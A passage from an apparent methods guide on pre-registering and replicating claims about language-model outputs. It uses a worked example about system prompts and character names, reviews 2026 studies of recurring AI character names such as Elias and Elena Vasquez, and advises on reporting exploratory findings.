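| 110 and 65 | 10.7 | 5.3 to 16.2 | Supported |
| 68 and 64 | 1.0 | −4.0 to 5.9 | Contradicted |
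| 84 and 66 | 4.3 | −0.9 to 9.5 | Inconclusive |

Statistical significance alone does not distinguish the last two results, since both intervals include zero. At the 95% level, 68 against 64 rules out a gap large enough for the researcher to care about, while 84 against 66 is compatible with both no gap and a gap of 9 points.

If there is no real gap and about 15% of stories contain a listed name, this design has an 86% chance of contradicting her claim and a 2.5% chance of supporting it. With 120 stories per prompt, the chance of a clear contradiction would be only 37% and most other results would be inconclusive, so small replications tend not to refute a false claim.

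"Supported" means that there is probably a gap in the predicted direction, but not necessarily one of at least 7.5 points. Concluding that would require the whole interval to be above 7.5. The permutation test in her form will usually agree with the interval if she sets its one-sided threshold at 0.025, but the two could disagree in a close case, so she registers that the interval decides.

### One test for the list or one for each name

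Her main test treats the five names as a single list. She could also test each name separately, but five independent tests at the 5% level would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. Holm's correction keeps this chance at 5% or less. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by five, the next by four, and so on. The first name whose product is above 0.05 fails, as do all the names after it.

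Suppose the supported result, 110 stories against 65, breaks down as follows. The columns total more than 110 and 65 because some stories contain two listed names.

| Name | Stories under A | Stories under B | p-value | After Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 38 | 14 | 0.0006 | 0.003 |
| Silas | 27 | 13 | 0.023 | 0.093 |
| Maren | 22 | 15 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Iris | 16 | 13 | 0.57 | 1 |
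| Tobias | 17 | 14 | 0.58 | 1 |

The p-value for the whole list is about 0.0001, but only Elena passes on her own, and she accounts for nearly half of the list's lead. The researcher could say that prompt A favours the list as a whole, but not that it favours each of the five names.

Which approach has more power depends on how many of the names really differ. If A doubled the rate of every name from 3% to 6%, the list test would need about 160 stories per prompt. Detecting the increase in one particular name would take about 1,100, because Holm's correction sets a threshold of 0.01 for the smallest of the five p-values. But if A tripled Elena's rate to 9% and left the others alone, the list test would need about 770 stories and a separate test of Elena only 360, since the other four names would mostly add noise. The researcher noticed a set of names rather than one, so she registers the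 list test as her main test and the five separate tests as secondary.

She should also register which tests the correction covers. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this because studies of language models produce so many possible comparisons. Chandrahas corrects for every comparison a study makes, including those it doesn't highlight. A published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, has 36 possible pairs. After correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant. All three had the same corrected p-value, 0.065, even though the gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points. Holm's method ranks comparisons by their uncorrected p-values, smallest first, and never gives one a smaller corrected value than the one before it, which can produce ties like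 this. The corrected values can therefore be used to decide which comparisons are significant, but not to compare the strength of evidence.

### Measuring repetition without a list

The list test can't detect a favourite name that the researcher failed to notice. To pick up repetition of that kind, she needs a list-free measure. Mozo Quesada and colleagues use the probability that two characters drawn at random share a name. If there are *N* characters and name *i* belongs to *c_i* of them, that probability is

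C = Σ_i c_i(c_i − 1) / [N(N − 1)].

The first character drawn has name *i* with probability c_i/N, and the second then has the same name with probability (c_i − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying the two probabilities and summing over all names gives the formula. If one name occurs 20 times among 100 characters and the other 80 names are unique, C is (20 × 19)/(100 × 99) = 380/9,900, or 3.8%. The unique names add nothing because c_i − 1 is zero for each of them.

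C measures how repetitive a model's names are, and researchers can compare it across languages and models without choosing any names. It doesn't show which names recur or distinguish one very common name from several fairly common ones. Four names shared by ten characters each would give 3.6%, almost the same as one name shared by twenty.

More importantly, two prompts can have the same C but produce different names. If A gave 20 Elenas and B gave 20 Silases, with every other name unique, C would be 3.8% for both. The researcher's claim is about which names appear, so C can't replace her list test. She could get closer by calculating the chance that a character drawn at random from A shares a name with one drawn from B. That chance would be zero in this example, but 4% if both prompts gave 20 Elenas.

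To compare C between A and B, she can shuffle the labels among whole stories, as in her main test. She shouldn't shuffle individual characters, because a model rarely gives two characters in one story the same name. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data with replacement, will often draw the same story twice, and the two copies share all their names, which inflates C. She must also decide what counts as the same name. Mozo Quesada and colleagues treat Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names in their main analysis, but also report results based on first names alone.

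### What counts as one observation

The registered test covers one request, and the model writes each story in a fresh conversation, so the stories are independent observations of what that request produces. They are not independent observations for a claim about stories in general, because stories from the same request tend to resemble each other. Fifty stories from one request therefore contain less information about other requests than fifty stories from fifty requests.

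The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts rather than within them. With *m* outputs from each prompt, clustering multiplies the variance of the overall average by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the number of independent outputs that would carry the same information as the outputs collected. It equals the number of outputs divided by the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. For ten prompts sampled 50 times each, with a correlation of ρ = 0.1 between outputs from the same prompt, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 500 outputs carry about as much information as 85 independent ones.

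| Prompts | Outputs per prompt | Total outputs | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 85 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 98 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 263 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 |

Spreading the original 500 stories over fifty prompts would triple the effective sample size, while generating ten times as many stories from the same ten prompts would barely increase it. However often a researcher repeats one prompt, its outputs count for at most 1/ρ independent ones, or ten in this case. The limit can be much lower. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times, and on one benchmark the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

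Ignoring the design effect can make a result look statistically significant when it isn't. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models 120 questions, such as "Who's the best real estate agent in Warsaw?", five times each and recorded whether each answer named a person. With ρ at 0.258 and 20 answers per question, the 2,400 answers held as much information as 407 independent ones. Nine of the English questions had exact translations into a local language. For these nine, the models named someone in 37% of answers to the English versions and 16% of answers to the translations. A test that treated all 360 answers as independent gave p = 0.000007, but correcting for clustering raised it to 0.074.

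The correction doesn't always matter so much. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, reports that its 8,830 responses to 350 prompts gave only as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, so its published confidence intervals were less than half as wide as they should have been. The main effects were still clear in a test that compared prompts instead of responses. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on a reading test where several questions shared a passage, but raised it by only 10% on another.

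#### When more samples help

The design effect gives too gloomy a picture if every request runs under both system prompts. Some requests may produce listed names more often than others, but that affects A and B alike and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The remaining problem is that the gap itself may vary from request to request. Miller gives a formula for comparisons of this kind:

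n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here *n* is the number of requests, *K* is the number of stories per request under each system prompt, and δ is the gap to detect. ω² is the variance of the true gap across requests, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between stories from the same request. More stories per request reduce only the effect of σ_A² and σ_B², whereas more requests reduce the effect of all three variances.

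Suppose the true gap varies between requests with a standard deviation of 10 points, so ω² is 0.01, and σ_A² and σ_B² add up to 0.30. With 20 requests and 21 stories per request under each system prompt, or 840 stories in total, the researcher could detect a gap of about 10 points with 80% power. Generating 4,000 stories from the same 20 requests would reduce the detectable gap to 7.5 points. Keeping the total at 840 stories but using 420 requests, with one story per request under each system prompt, would reduce it to 7.6 points. These figures include an allowance for having few requests, calculated with a formula in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026). The allowance raises the detectable gap by about 5% with 20 requests and by a third with five.

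Adding new requests is more efficient in this example, but extra samples clearly help too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that they often help a great deal. When two models answer the same questions, chance variation in their answers usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. Pairing the answers and averaging over many per problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

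Wang compared models' accuracy, but the effect of a system prompt on names might vary more from one request to the next. A pilot with a few requests and many stories for each would give the researcher a rough estimate of ω². Without a pilot, she should add requests first, because writing another one takes very little work and her claim is about requests in general.

### Registering several specifications

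A sceptic could call the test arbitrary because the researcher registered one wording, one temperature and one checkpoint, and other equally reasonable choices might have given a different answer. Vaccaro accepts that no single study can show that a finding holds under every reasonable specification. She suggests registering a set of specifications to test more of them, and mentions three ways to combine the results: a specification curve, which shows every result in order of size; hierarchical pooling, which estimates the average effect and how much it really varies; and a worst-case summary.

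At 420 stories per prompt, all twelve of the name researcher's possible batches would cost about $100. Suppose they gave these gaps:

| Checkpoint | Gaps in its four batches, in points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9, 10, 12, 14 | 11.3 |
| Second | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 6.0 |
| Third | −1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.3 |

The median of the twelve batches is 6 points, which summarizes the set fairly but describes two of the three checkpoints poorly. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes noise from prompt wording from the effects of fixed choices such as model and temperature. Averaging over many prompt wordings reduces the noise they cause, provided that they all ask for the same thing. The influence of a model or temperature remains however many outputs the researcher collects with it, so she should show how the result changes with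 each one. If she registers the median, she should therefore also commit to publishing the averages for each checkpoint and temperature.

A worst-case rule suits the claim that the gap appears under every specification, but requiring all twelve batches to be significant would be too strict. If the true gap were 7.5 points in every batch, each batch would have an 80% chance of passing, but all twelve would pass only 7% of the time. Sampling noise alone would bring the smallest observed gap down to about 3 points on average. She could instead require that no batch contradicts the claim under her three-way rule. With the same true gap, the replication would meet that condition about 74% of the time.

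Registering a set still leaves some arbitrariness, since she chose the two wordings and the three checkpoints, but it lets readers see how far the evidence extends. Her current claim covers only one specification, so she submits the form with that specification and 420 requests under each prompt.

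## What the published studies of recurring AI character names have shown

Five studies published in 2026 make claims like the name researcher's about real models. None mentions a pre-registration or outputs that the researchers left unread for a later test. All five are therefore exploratory, but some are weaker than others, depending on how the researchers chose the names, which outputs they counted them in, and whether anyone else has found the same names in other outputs.

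### Eleven words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno chose their words from the same 20,000 stories in which they counted them. They used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, to extract first names, places and occupations from all the stories, and kept the 663 words that at least two of the four story-writing models had used. They then used a changepoint analysis, which looks for the place where a curve changes course, to select the 11 most common. These are the names Elias, Mara and Elara; the word "lighthouse"; and the occupations keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. At least one of the 11 appears in 88.3% of the stories.

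Choosing words this way could produce a large gap by chance in a study of 200 stories, but chance adds almost nothing in a study of 20,000. The 95% interval around 88.3% extends less than half a percentage point either way. Elias appears in 5,294 stories, Mara in 3,345, Elara in 2,627 and the next name, Marcus, in 1,822. Elara's lead of 805 stories over Marcus is about 12 standard deviations, so another 20,000 stories from the same models and prompts would almost certainly have the same three most common names.

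It is much less certain that other prompts would give the same result, because the five requests were all close variants of "Write a story" and amount to little more than one prompt. Hamilton and Mimno used small models to save money. They report that larger models in the same families write similar stories, but they give no figures for the larger models.

The reach across models is doubtful too, as their own counts per million words show.

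| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | OLMo 7b Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

Each name comes mostly from one model. Gemini used Mara about once in two million words, and Claude hardly used any of the three names. Elias appears in 26.5% of stories on average, but that average includes one model that uses the name constantly and another that almost never does. If Hamilton and Mimno had sampled four other models, they might have found three other names. Their abstract still reports "little difference between models", and 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* repeated the phrase to a much larger audience. The phrase describes the lighthouses better than the names, since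 all four models write about lighthouses often, though Claude does so nearly seven times as much as GPT.

#### What the comparison with human writing adds

Hamilton and Mimno also counted the 11 words in human-written texts. Elias is about 900 times rarer in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 than in the generated stories. Only 50 of 272,600 amateur stories from a Reddit forum contain it. The Reddit counts for all 11 words add up to 3,890, so at most 1.4% of those stories contain any of them, compared with 88.3% of the generated ones. Length doesn't explain the difference, because the Reddit stories average about 675 words and the generated ones about 640.

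These figures rule out the idea that the models simply use names that are common in fiction. They are less useful for measuring how much more repetitive models are than people, for two reasons. First, Hamilton and Mimno chose the words because they were common in the generated stories. Many of the 11 most common names and jobs on Reddit would likewise be rarer in the generated stories. A fairer comparison would select 11 words from the human stories by the same rule and see what share of those stories they cover. Second, the forum's members were answering thousands of different prompts, while the models were answering practically one. Nobody knows how often a thousand people would repeat each other if told only to write a story.

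In the last part of the study, Hamilton and Mimno look for the source of the words in OLMo 3's public training data. Of the 78,958 stories used in the later stages of the model's training, 3,053 contain at least one of the 11 words. They conclude that frequency alone can't explain the pattern, and they only speculate about what does. Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe the same result as an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to those 3,053 stories. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because the 3,053 include any story with a baker or a mayor in it, and no one has retrained the model without them to see whether Elias disappears.

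### Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, studied the names that models give to fictional experts. In an earlier project with two colleagues, they had found by chance that a "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" recurred in models trained on text written by Claude, and a web search for her turned up the wider pattern. They then sent each of nine Claude checkpoints 30 requests for a single expert and 30 for a pair of experts. They tracked nine full names, but don't say whether they chose them before or after reading the replies.

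One clear advantage over Hamilton and Mimno's design is that the 30 requests differ from each other (a marine biologist's biography, a fake press release, a character for a thriller), so each reply is close to an independent observation about requests for fictional experts. The appendix prints them all. With only 30 requests, though, the rates are rough. These are the results for Elena Vasquez when the request was for one expert, with 95% intervals added.

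| Claude checkpoint, by release date | Replies with Elena Vasquez, of 30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 20 | 49–81% |
| Opus 4 | 9 | 17–48% |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 7–34% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2–21% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 12–41% |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 17–48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 7 | 12–41% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2–21% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3–26% |

Brzozowski and Chung write that her rate decays "monotonically" from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.6, but it falls to 2 of 30, rises to 9, and then falls again. The description is accurate only for the three Sonnet models, whose counts are 20, 2 and 2. Most of the changes could be noise, but a drop as large as the one from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

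#### Is the couple extinct?

Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appeared together in 7, 6, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 1 of each checkpoint's 30 replies to requests for two experts, with the checkpoints in the same order. The pair appeared in none of Sonnet 4.6's replies, and Brzozowski and Chung call it "fully extinct" in that model, but 0 in 30 is compatible with any rate up to about 11%. Lowering that limit below 1% would have taken about 380 replies without the pair. The overall decline is better supported, because the pair appeared in 17 of 90 replies from the first three checkpoints and only 2 of 90 from the last three.

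They attribute the decline to "active" suppression when Anthropic releases a model. That may be right, but the counts can't show it, because a change in the training data could also make a name rarer without anyone intending it.

Their central claim is that a model which has picked Elena is more likely to pick Marcus. The 23% they quote for Sonnet 4 is poor evidence for this. Elena was in 18 of that model's 30 replies and Marcus in 9, so if the names were independent, we would expect both in 18 × 9 / 30 = 5.4 replies. Both appeared in 7. The evidence from the other checkpoints is stronger. The same calculation summed over all nine gives 12.8 expected coincidences, against 26 observed, which is far more than chance would produce. Some of that excess may come from the requests, though. If a request for a thriller makes both names more likely than a request for a grant proposal does, they will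 coincide more often than this calculation predicts even if the model chooses them separately. Repeating each request 20 or 30 times would settle this, since the names could then be compared within a single request.

Brzozowski and Chung compare companies by each model family's peak rate, which also introduces a selection effect. The favourite name for OpenAI's models, Elara Voss, peaks at 23% (7 of 30), the highest rate among the 11 OpenAI checkpoints given the single-expert requests. If all 11 used the name at a true rate of 13%, the highest count would still average about 7 in 30. The Gemini figure doesn't have this problem because they tested only one Gemini checkpoint, which named its expert Aris Thorne in 93% of replies (79–98%).

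#### Looking for the names elsewhere

Brzozowski and Chung describe their method as predicting names from the models and then confirming them on the web, but their search terms guaranteed much of the confirmation. All 816 pages they collected for Elara Voss mention her name, which was in every search that produced them. The searches for the Claude couple, most of which included both names, found both on 89% of pages.

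A comparison with control surnames is more informative. On ResearchGate, a site where academics share papers, the number of pages combining two of the suspect surnames rose to 62 a month in April 2026, while the number combining ordinary surnames such as Ramirez and Weber stayed between 2 and 11. Part of the gap may come from the searches, because the appendix gives three pages of results as the default and one for the controls. That wouldn't explain the sudden rise in suspect surnames in December 2025.

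The best check came from Zenodo, a public archive for research papers. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journals that don't exist and found 1,655 fake papers. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77. This is a held-out test of sorts, because the search didn't include any author's name and she could easily have ranked lower.

The archive is an imperfect held-out test. The researchers found the two journal titles among papers they had collected by searching for the suspect names, so the journals were already likely to contain a few of those names. Elena Vasquez's lead is also slim, since Liam Chen, who was never on their list, has 74 papers. Nearly all the papers went up in March and April 2026, apparently from one automated operation, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,655. Marcus Chen isn't among the five most frequent authors. The archive supports the claim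 that Elena Vasquez turns up wherever people publish AI-written text without changing the names, but it gives little support for pairing her with Marcus Chen.

### Marcus Chen, 100 times out of 100

For the 2026 blog post *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each of nine roles, and published every answer. Voss used no name list. The test was meant to check an earlier impression that Claude kept proposing the same names, including the surname Voss.

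All 100 software developers were named Marcus Chen. The 95% interval runs from 96% to 100%, so chance doesn't explain this, even though it is the most extreme of the nine results and Voss may have tried other roles without reporting them. Such a uniform result is unusual, however. When the request was for "the protagonist", the most common full name was Mara Chen, with 11 of 100, and Marcus Chen appeared once.

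Brzozowski and Chung also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found Marcus Chen in none of 30 replies about a single expert and 3 of 30 about a pair. One of the single-expert requests asked for a realistic name for a fictional computer scientist. They cite the result from Voss as corroboration, and it confirms that the name is a favourite of this model. But neither 100% nor 0% can be quoted as the model's overall rate of using the name, because the rate depends almost entirely on the request.

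In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models for a random first name about 37,500 times, under 360 combinations of model, gender and wording. In nine combinations, every reply was the same name. Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" 100 times out of 100 to the simplest request for a man's name. Sonnet 4.5 chose Marcus for 26% of men under the simple wording. When Smith instructed it in the system prompt to imagine all the names in human history and choose evenly among them, its most common name for men became Hiroshi, at 20%, and its most common name for women changed from Emma, at 8%, to Amara, at 48%. The longer instruction also reduced the variety of this model's choices, from the equivalent of about 15 equally likely names to about 9 by a standard measure.

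A researcher who listed the names produced by the first wording and then looked only for those names under the second would have found almost none of them, and might have concluded that the model had stopped repeating itself. Counting every name, as both Voss and Smith did, avoids that mistake.

### Every name from 20 models

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also counted every name, and measured repetition by the chance that two characters share a name. They asked models for stories in English, Spanish, French and German that included five given pictures or words in a fixed order. For each model, they generated about 200 stories with an ordinary prompt, then about 200 more with each of seven methods for making names more varied.

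Only 11 of their 20 models are distinct. Qwen 3.6, for example, appears four times, with text or picture input and with or without a reasoning mode. One of the 11 is a copy of Gemma that other researchers had retrained to avoid stock phrases. The statistical tests treat all 20 as separate observations, so the p-values are somewhat too small, though this hardly matters for the larger effects.

#### Which names recur

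With the ordinary prompt, Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. Elara was the most common in English, with 18% of named characters, Leo in Spanish and French, and Elias in German. The most common generated names were mostly different from those parents choose most often. French was the only language in which any of the top five generated names was also in the top five in the birth register, and Leo accounted for 17% of characters in French but 0.7% of births. Tiber, the second most common name in English, came almost entirely from Gemma, which is in the sample three times.

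Beyond the few most frequent names, the languages have few names in common. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared the 50 most frequent names in each pair of languages and divided the number of shared names by the number of distinct names across both lists. The average was 0.094, which corresponds to about nine shared names. They conclude that a list of overused names made for one language won't work in another.

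That seems reasonable, but the 0.094 is hard to interpret alone. Some of the 50 names in each list probably made it through a few lucky appearances, and even two lists drawn from different stories in the same language wouldn't match perfectly. Because the data are public, anyone could split the English stories in half at random and compare the two lists to see how much of the mismatch is due to language.

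#### What happens when a prompt bans the favourites

One of the seven methods gave each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. The models mostly avoided those names but began to overuse others. Gemma had named 68 characters Tiber, and under the ban it named 44 characters Hemlock and 36 Fitzwilliam. Ministral went from 30 characters named Elias to 42 named Veyra. The names also became stranger, with the share of English characters whose first name is in the American birth records falling from 52% to 20%.

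Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this the balloon effect. On average the ban removed most of the repetition, although they write that the new names "concentrate just as heavily" as the old ones. They split the collision probability between names that made up at least 2% of a model's characters under the ordinary prompt and all other names. The ban cut the first part from 7.0% to 0.2% and raised the second from 0.2% to 1.4%. In a few models the new names did concentrate as heavily as the old ones, and Llama 3.3, which hardly named its characters until the ban drew attention to names, became almost three times as repetitive.

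Some of that rise would have occurred even without new favourites. The five most common names had accounted for about 45% of the characters in a typical model, and other names had to fill those places. If every other name grew in proportion, the second part would rise from 0.2% to about 0.7%, or half of what they found. The rest of the rise, along with individual cases such as Hemlock, is the evidence that models settle on new names. A study that counted only the banned names would have missed this and reported a complete success.

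#### A result that is true by construction

The method that Mozo Quesada and colleagues recommend works better than the ban. The model first writes a story with blanks for the names, then proposes five sets of names to fill them. A program counts the names used so far and rejects any set containing a name that accounts for 2% or more of the characters in either the ordinary stories or the current run. This method reduced collisions among the previously common names to zero.

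The same 2% limit defines an old favourite, so the program had excluded those names before anyone measured them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues acknowledge that the zero is "expected by construction" and would be weak evidence for any method that works by rejecting names. They ask readers to look at the other names, where the collision probability was 0.4%, lower than under any rival method that discouraged repetition by a list or a reviewer. But the program also rejects new names once they become common in a run, so this figure is partly built in too. It is also slightly higher than the 0.2% for the same kind of names under the ordinary prompt. The share of names that appear in the birth records is better evidence, because the program doesn't control it. This share stayed at 44% in English, compared with 20% under the ban.

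They also ran the method without the counting program, and repetition still fell by 89%, compared with 95% for the full version. Most of the improvement therefore comes from asking the model for several sets of names and drawing one at random.

### Which findings other people have repeated

The clearest replication was unplanned. Hamilton and Mimno found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used the name Elias more than any other. Mozo Quesada and colleagues later used the same model with different requests and their own method of extracting names, and Elias again came first, with 75 characters in about 200 stories. They had read the earlier paper, but because they counted every name, knowing about Elias couldn't have biased the result. They also say that Elias leads in all four languages for this model, but by their own counts it leads in only three, since Elian is ahead in Spanish by 13 to 9.

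| Claim | Source | Repeated by another team? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favours Elias | Hamilton and Mimno | Yes, by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, with new prompts and three new languages |
| Claude models favour Marcus when asked only for a name | Voss | Yes, by Smith, for the first name alone |
| Eleven words cover 88.3% of stories from plain requests | Hamilton and Mimno | No |
| Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appear together more than chance allows | Brzozowski and Chung | No |
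| Newer Claude checkpoints use Elena Vasquez less | Brzozowski and Chung | No |
| A ban on favourite names creates new favourites | Mozo Quesada and colleagues | No |

A second source gives modest support for the finding that the name Elena Vasquez recurs. When Voss asked Sonnet 4.5 to name "the protagonist", the name appeared in 5 of 100 answers, a similar rate to the 2 of 30 that Brzozowski and Chung found for the same model. Smith found that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 chose from a wider range of first names than the models before them. This is consistent with the name's decline in newer models, but it concerns variety in general and not this name in particular.

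404 Media reports that the software engineer Daniel May noticed the name Elias Thorne earlier in 2026, before Hamilton and Mimno's paper, and that when he asked Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini to "tell me a story", he often got stories with lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers. Hamilton and Mimno didn't test any models from the companies behind two of those three. May's trial was informal and gives no rates.

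The broadest claim, that language models draw on a narrow stock of names, has support from work that wasn't designed to test it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports which first names filled 108,579 slots in its safety-training prompts, which were in about 30 languages. Elena was the most common, and Marcus, Leo and Elara were all in the top ten, but Elias wasn't in the top 15. The rates were far lower than in the story studies. Elena filled 2.7% of the slots, and 17,156 names occurred only once. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports that 1.1 million poems by 16 models relied heavily on a small set of stock words, opening phrases and rhymes, but that each model also had a distinctive vocabulary. This is similar to the findings on names, where repetition is widespread but the favourites vary from model to model.

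Anyone could test one of the unrepeated claims without generating new stories. Hamilton and Mimno published their 11 words in May 2026, and Mozo Quesada and colleagues have released all 44,782 stories they generated between May and July. Counting the 11 words in the English stories written with the ordinary prompt would be a held-out test of the list on different requests and mostly different models. The pictures that each story had to include would affect how often a lighthouse or a baker appeared, so the three names on the list, Elias, Mara and Elara, would be a fairer test. Whoever runs it should write down in advance how many stories must contain at least one of these names for the list to pass, and should report Gemini separately because it is the only model both teams used.

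## Reporting exploratory findings and failed replications

All five studies of character names were made public without a confirmatory test. This let other researchers look for the same names early, but the press also repeated Hamilton and Mimno's overstatement about "little difference between models". Anyone who finds an interesting but untested pattern has to decide whether to publish it now, labelled as exploratory, wait for a replication, or drop it.

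### Publish now, wait or drop it

The name researcher should run her replication before telling anyone about the pattern, because it would cost only $8.40 and take a few hours. If she publishes first, and twenty readers each spend a day following up a pattern that has a 10% chance of being real, they will waste 18 days on average.

Publishing at once makes more sense when a delay could hurt someone. Suppose a researcher asks a model for children's doses of a common medicine and finds 3 dangerous answers in 50. One dangerous answer is enough to show that the model can give them, so that claim doesn't need a replication. She could warn the developer and the public the same day, adding that the 6% rate is a first estimate from questions she picked herself, with an interval from about 2% to 16%.

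If the provider is about to retire the checkpoint, she can generate the 840 stories straight away and keep them unread until she has registered the test, so the shutdown date isn't necessarily a reason to publish. If she can't generate them, she can still release the stories she has so that other people can at least check her counts.

Dropping a weak pattern is often sensible, but dropping it without reporting the result can mislead others. Suppose twenty people test the same nonexistent gap with her decision rule. Each has a 2.5% chance of a result that supports the claim, so the chance that at least one of them gets such a result is 40%. If only one does and the other nineteen publish nothing, readers will see one success and no failures. A two-line note from each of the nineteen, with the counts and a link to the data, would prevent this.

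### What an exploratory report should contain

If the researcher published the results from her first 200 stories without a replication, readers would need enough information to judge how much her search contributed to them.

| What readers need | What she provides |
|---|---|
| The origin of the list | "I chose the five names after reading the 200 stories in which I then counted them." |
| The extent of the search | "I made 234 requests, tried two wordings and two temperatures, and cut the list from ten names to five." |
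| All the names | Counts under A and B for all forty names, including the five that lean most towards B |
| The size of the effect | "The list scored 37 hits under A and 13 under B. With shuffled labels, lists chosen in the same way led by about 24.5 hits on average." |
| A p-value that allows for the selection | "More than half of the shuffles gave a gap at least as large as mine (p ≈ 0.6)." |
| The raw outputs | Every story she generated, with its prompts and settings, including abandoned batches and unfinished stories |
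| A test that could refute the claim | "If new stories give a 95% interval that lies entirely below 7.5 points, I am wrong." |

Showing all forty names matters because a reader who sees only Elena, Silas, Maren, Tobias and Iris will think that A has its own set of names. The full table would show that B also has five favourites, with an equally large lead.

She leaves out the p-value of 0.0009, which assumes that she chose the names in advance. Søgaard and colleagues describe a common convention that p-values lack their usual diagnostic value in exploratory work. Many researchers replace them with confidence intervals, but selection distorts those too. In the old stories, 34 of 100 under A and 12 of 100 under B contain a listed name, and the usual formula gives an interval of 11 to 33 percentage points for the gap. That interval makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it is centred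 on a gap that she selected for being large. She could give an interval for each of the forty names instead, with a warning that about two of the forty will exclude zero by chance.

### Rewriting an abstract

Here is how she might have summarised the 200 stories if she had wanted to impress people:

> Language models have hidden naming habits that the right prompt can unlock. I predicted that a literary persona would trigger a distinctive set of names. Across 200 stories, five signature names were almost three times as common under the persona (37 against 13, p < 0.001). This robust effect reveals how prompts reshape a model's imagination.

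The counts are correct, but almost everything else goes beyond the evidence. An accurate version is longer and duller:

> I read 200 short stories by one model (examplemodel-2026-06-15, temperature 1), and some names seemed more common when the system prompt asked for a novelist than when it asked for a helpful assistant. I then listed the five names, out of forty, with the strongest tilt towards the novelist prompt. They had 37 hits under that prompt and 13 under the other. Lists chosen in the same way from shuffled data usually did at least as well (p ≈ 0.6), so these stories give little evidence that the prompt changes the names. Before this I tried two wordings and two temperatures. All the stories and the counts for every name are public. A test on 420 new stories per prompt could refute the idea.

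The revision omits "I predicted" because she made no prediction, and "robust" because she tested one combination of prompts and settings. It also replaces "language models" with one dated checkpoint. It uses the past tense "scored" because the result describes 200 existing stories. "The model favours these names" would be a claim about stories it hasn't written yet. She can use the present tense if the replication succeeds.

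Lange and colleagues point out that one study can contain both exploratory and confirmatory results, so a single label for the whole paper may not be enough. If she publishes the old and new stories together, she should label each result where she states it, including in the abstract, because many people will read only the abstract.

### When the replication fails or half succeeds

Suppose the 840 new stories contradict her claim. She could write:

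> A listed name appeared in 68 of 420 stories under prompt A and 64 of 420 under prompt B, a gap of 1.0 percentage point (95% interval −4.0 to 5.9). By the rule I registered, this contradicts my claim.

That should be at the top of the report. If she has already published the exploratory count, she should add the new result to the original post too, because people will keep finding that post through old links.

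The name researcher shouldn't go on to say that system prompts have no effect on names. As the sceptic in Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue explains, one successful setting can show that a technique sometimes works, but showing that it never works would require trying every setting. Her original claim was about one checkpoint and one request, so 840 stories are enough to contradict it, but they don't rule out an effect of other prompts.

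After a failed replication, a researcher can easily think of reasons why the test was unfair, such as that the provider changed the model or that the effect needs longer stories. Either may be true, but each is a new exploratory hypothesis that needs its own test. She also has to report the first failure alongside any later attempt. A reviewer of Søgaard and colleagues' paper suggested that researchers publish an intermediate report on each registered study before they register the next hypothesis, so that an unwelcome result can't be left out of the final version.

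If the list of names passes as a whole but only "Elena" passes individually, an accurate title would be about the list or about "Elena", and the report would give the other four names with their intervals. If the result is inconclusive, as with 84 stories against 66, calling it "a promising trend" would be as wrong as calling it "no effect".

#### Departing from the plan

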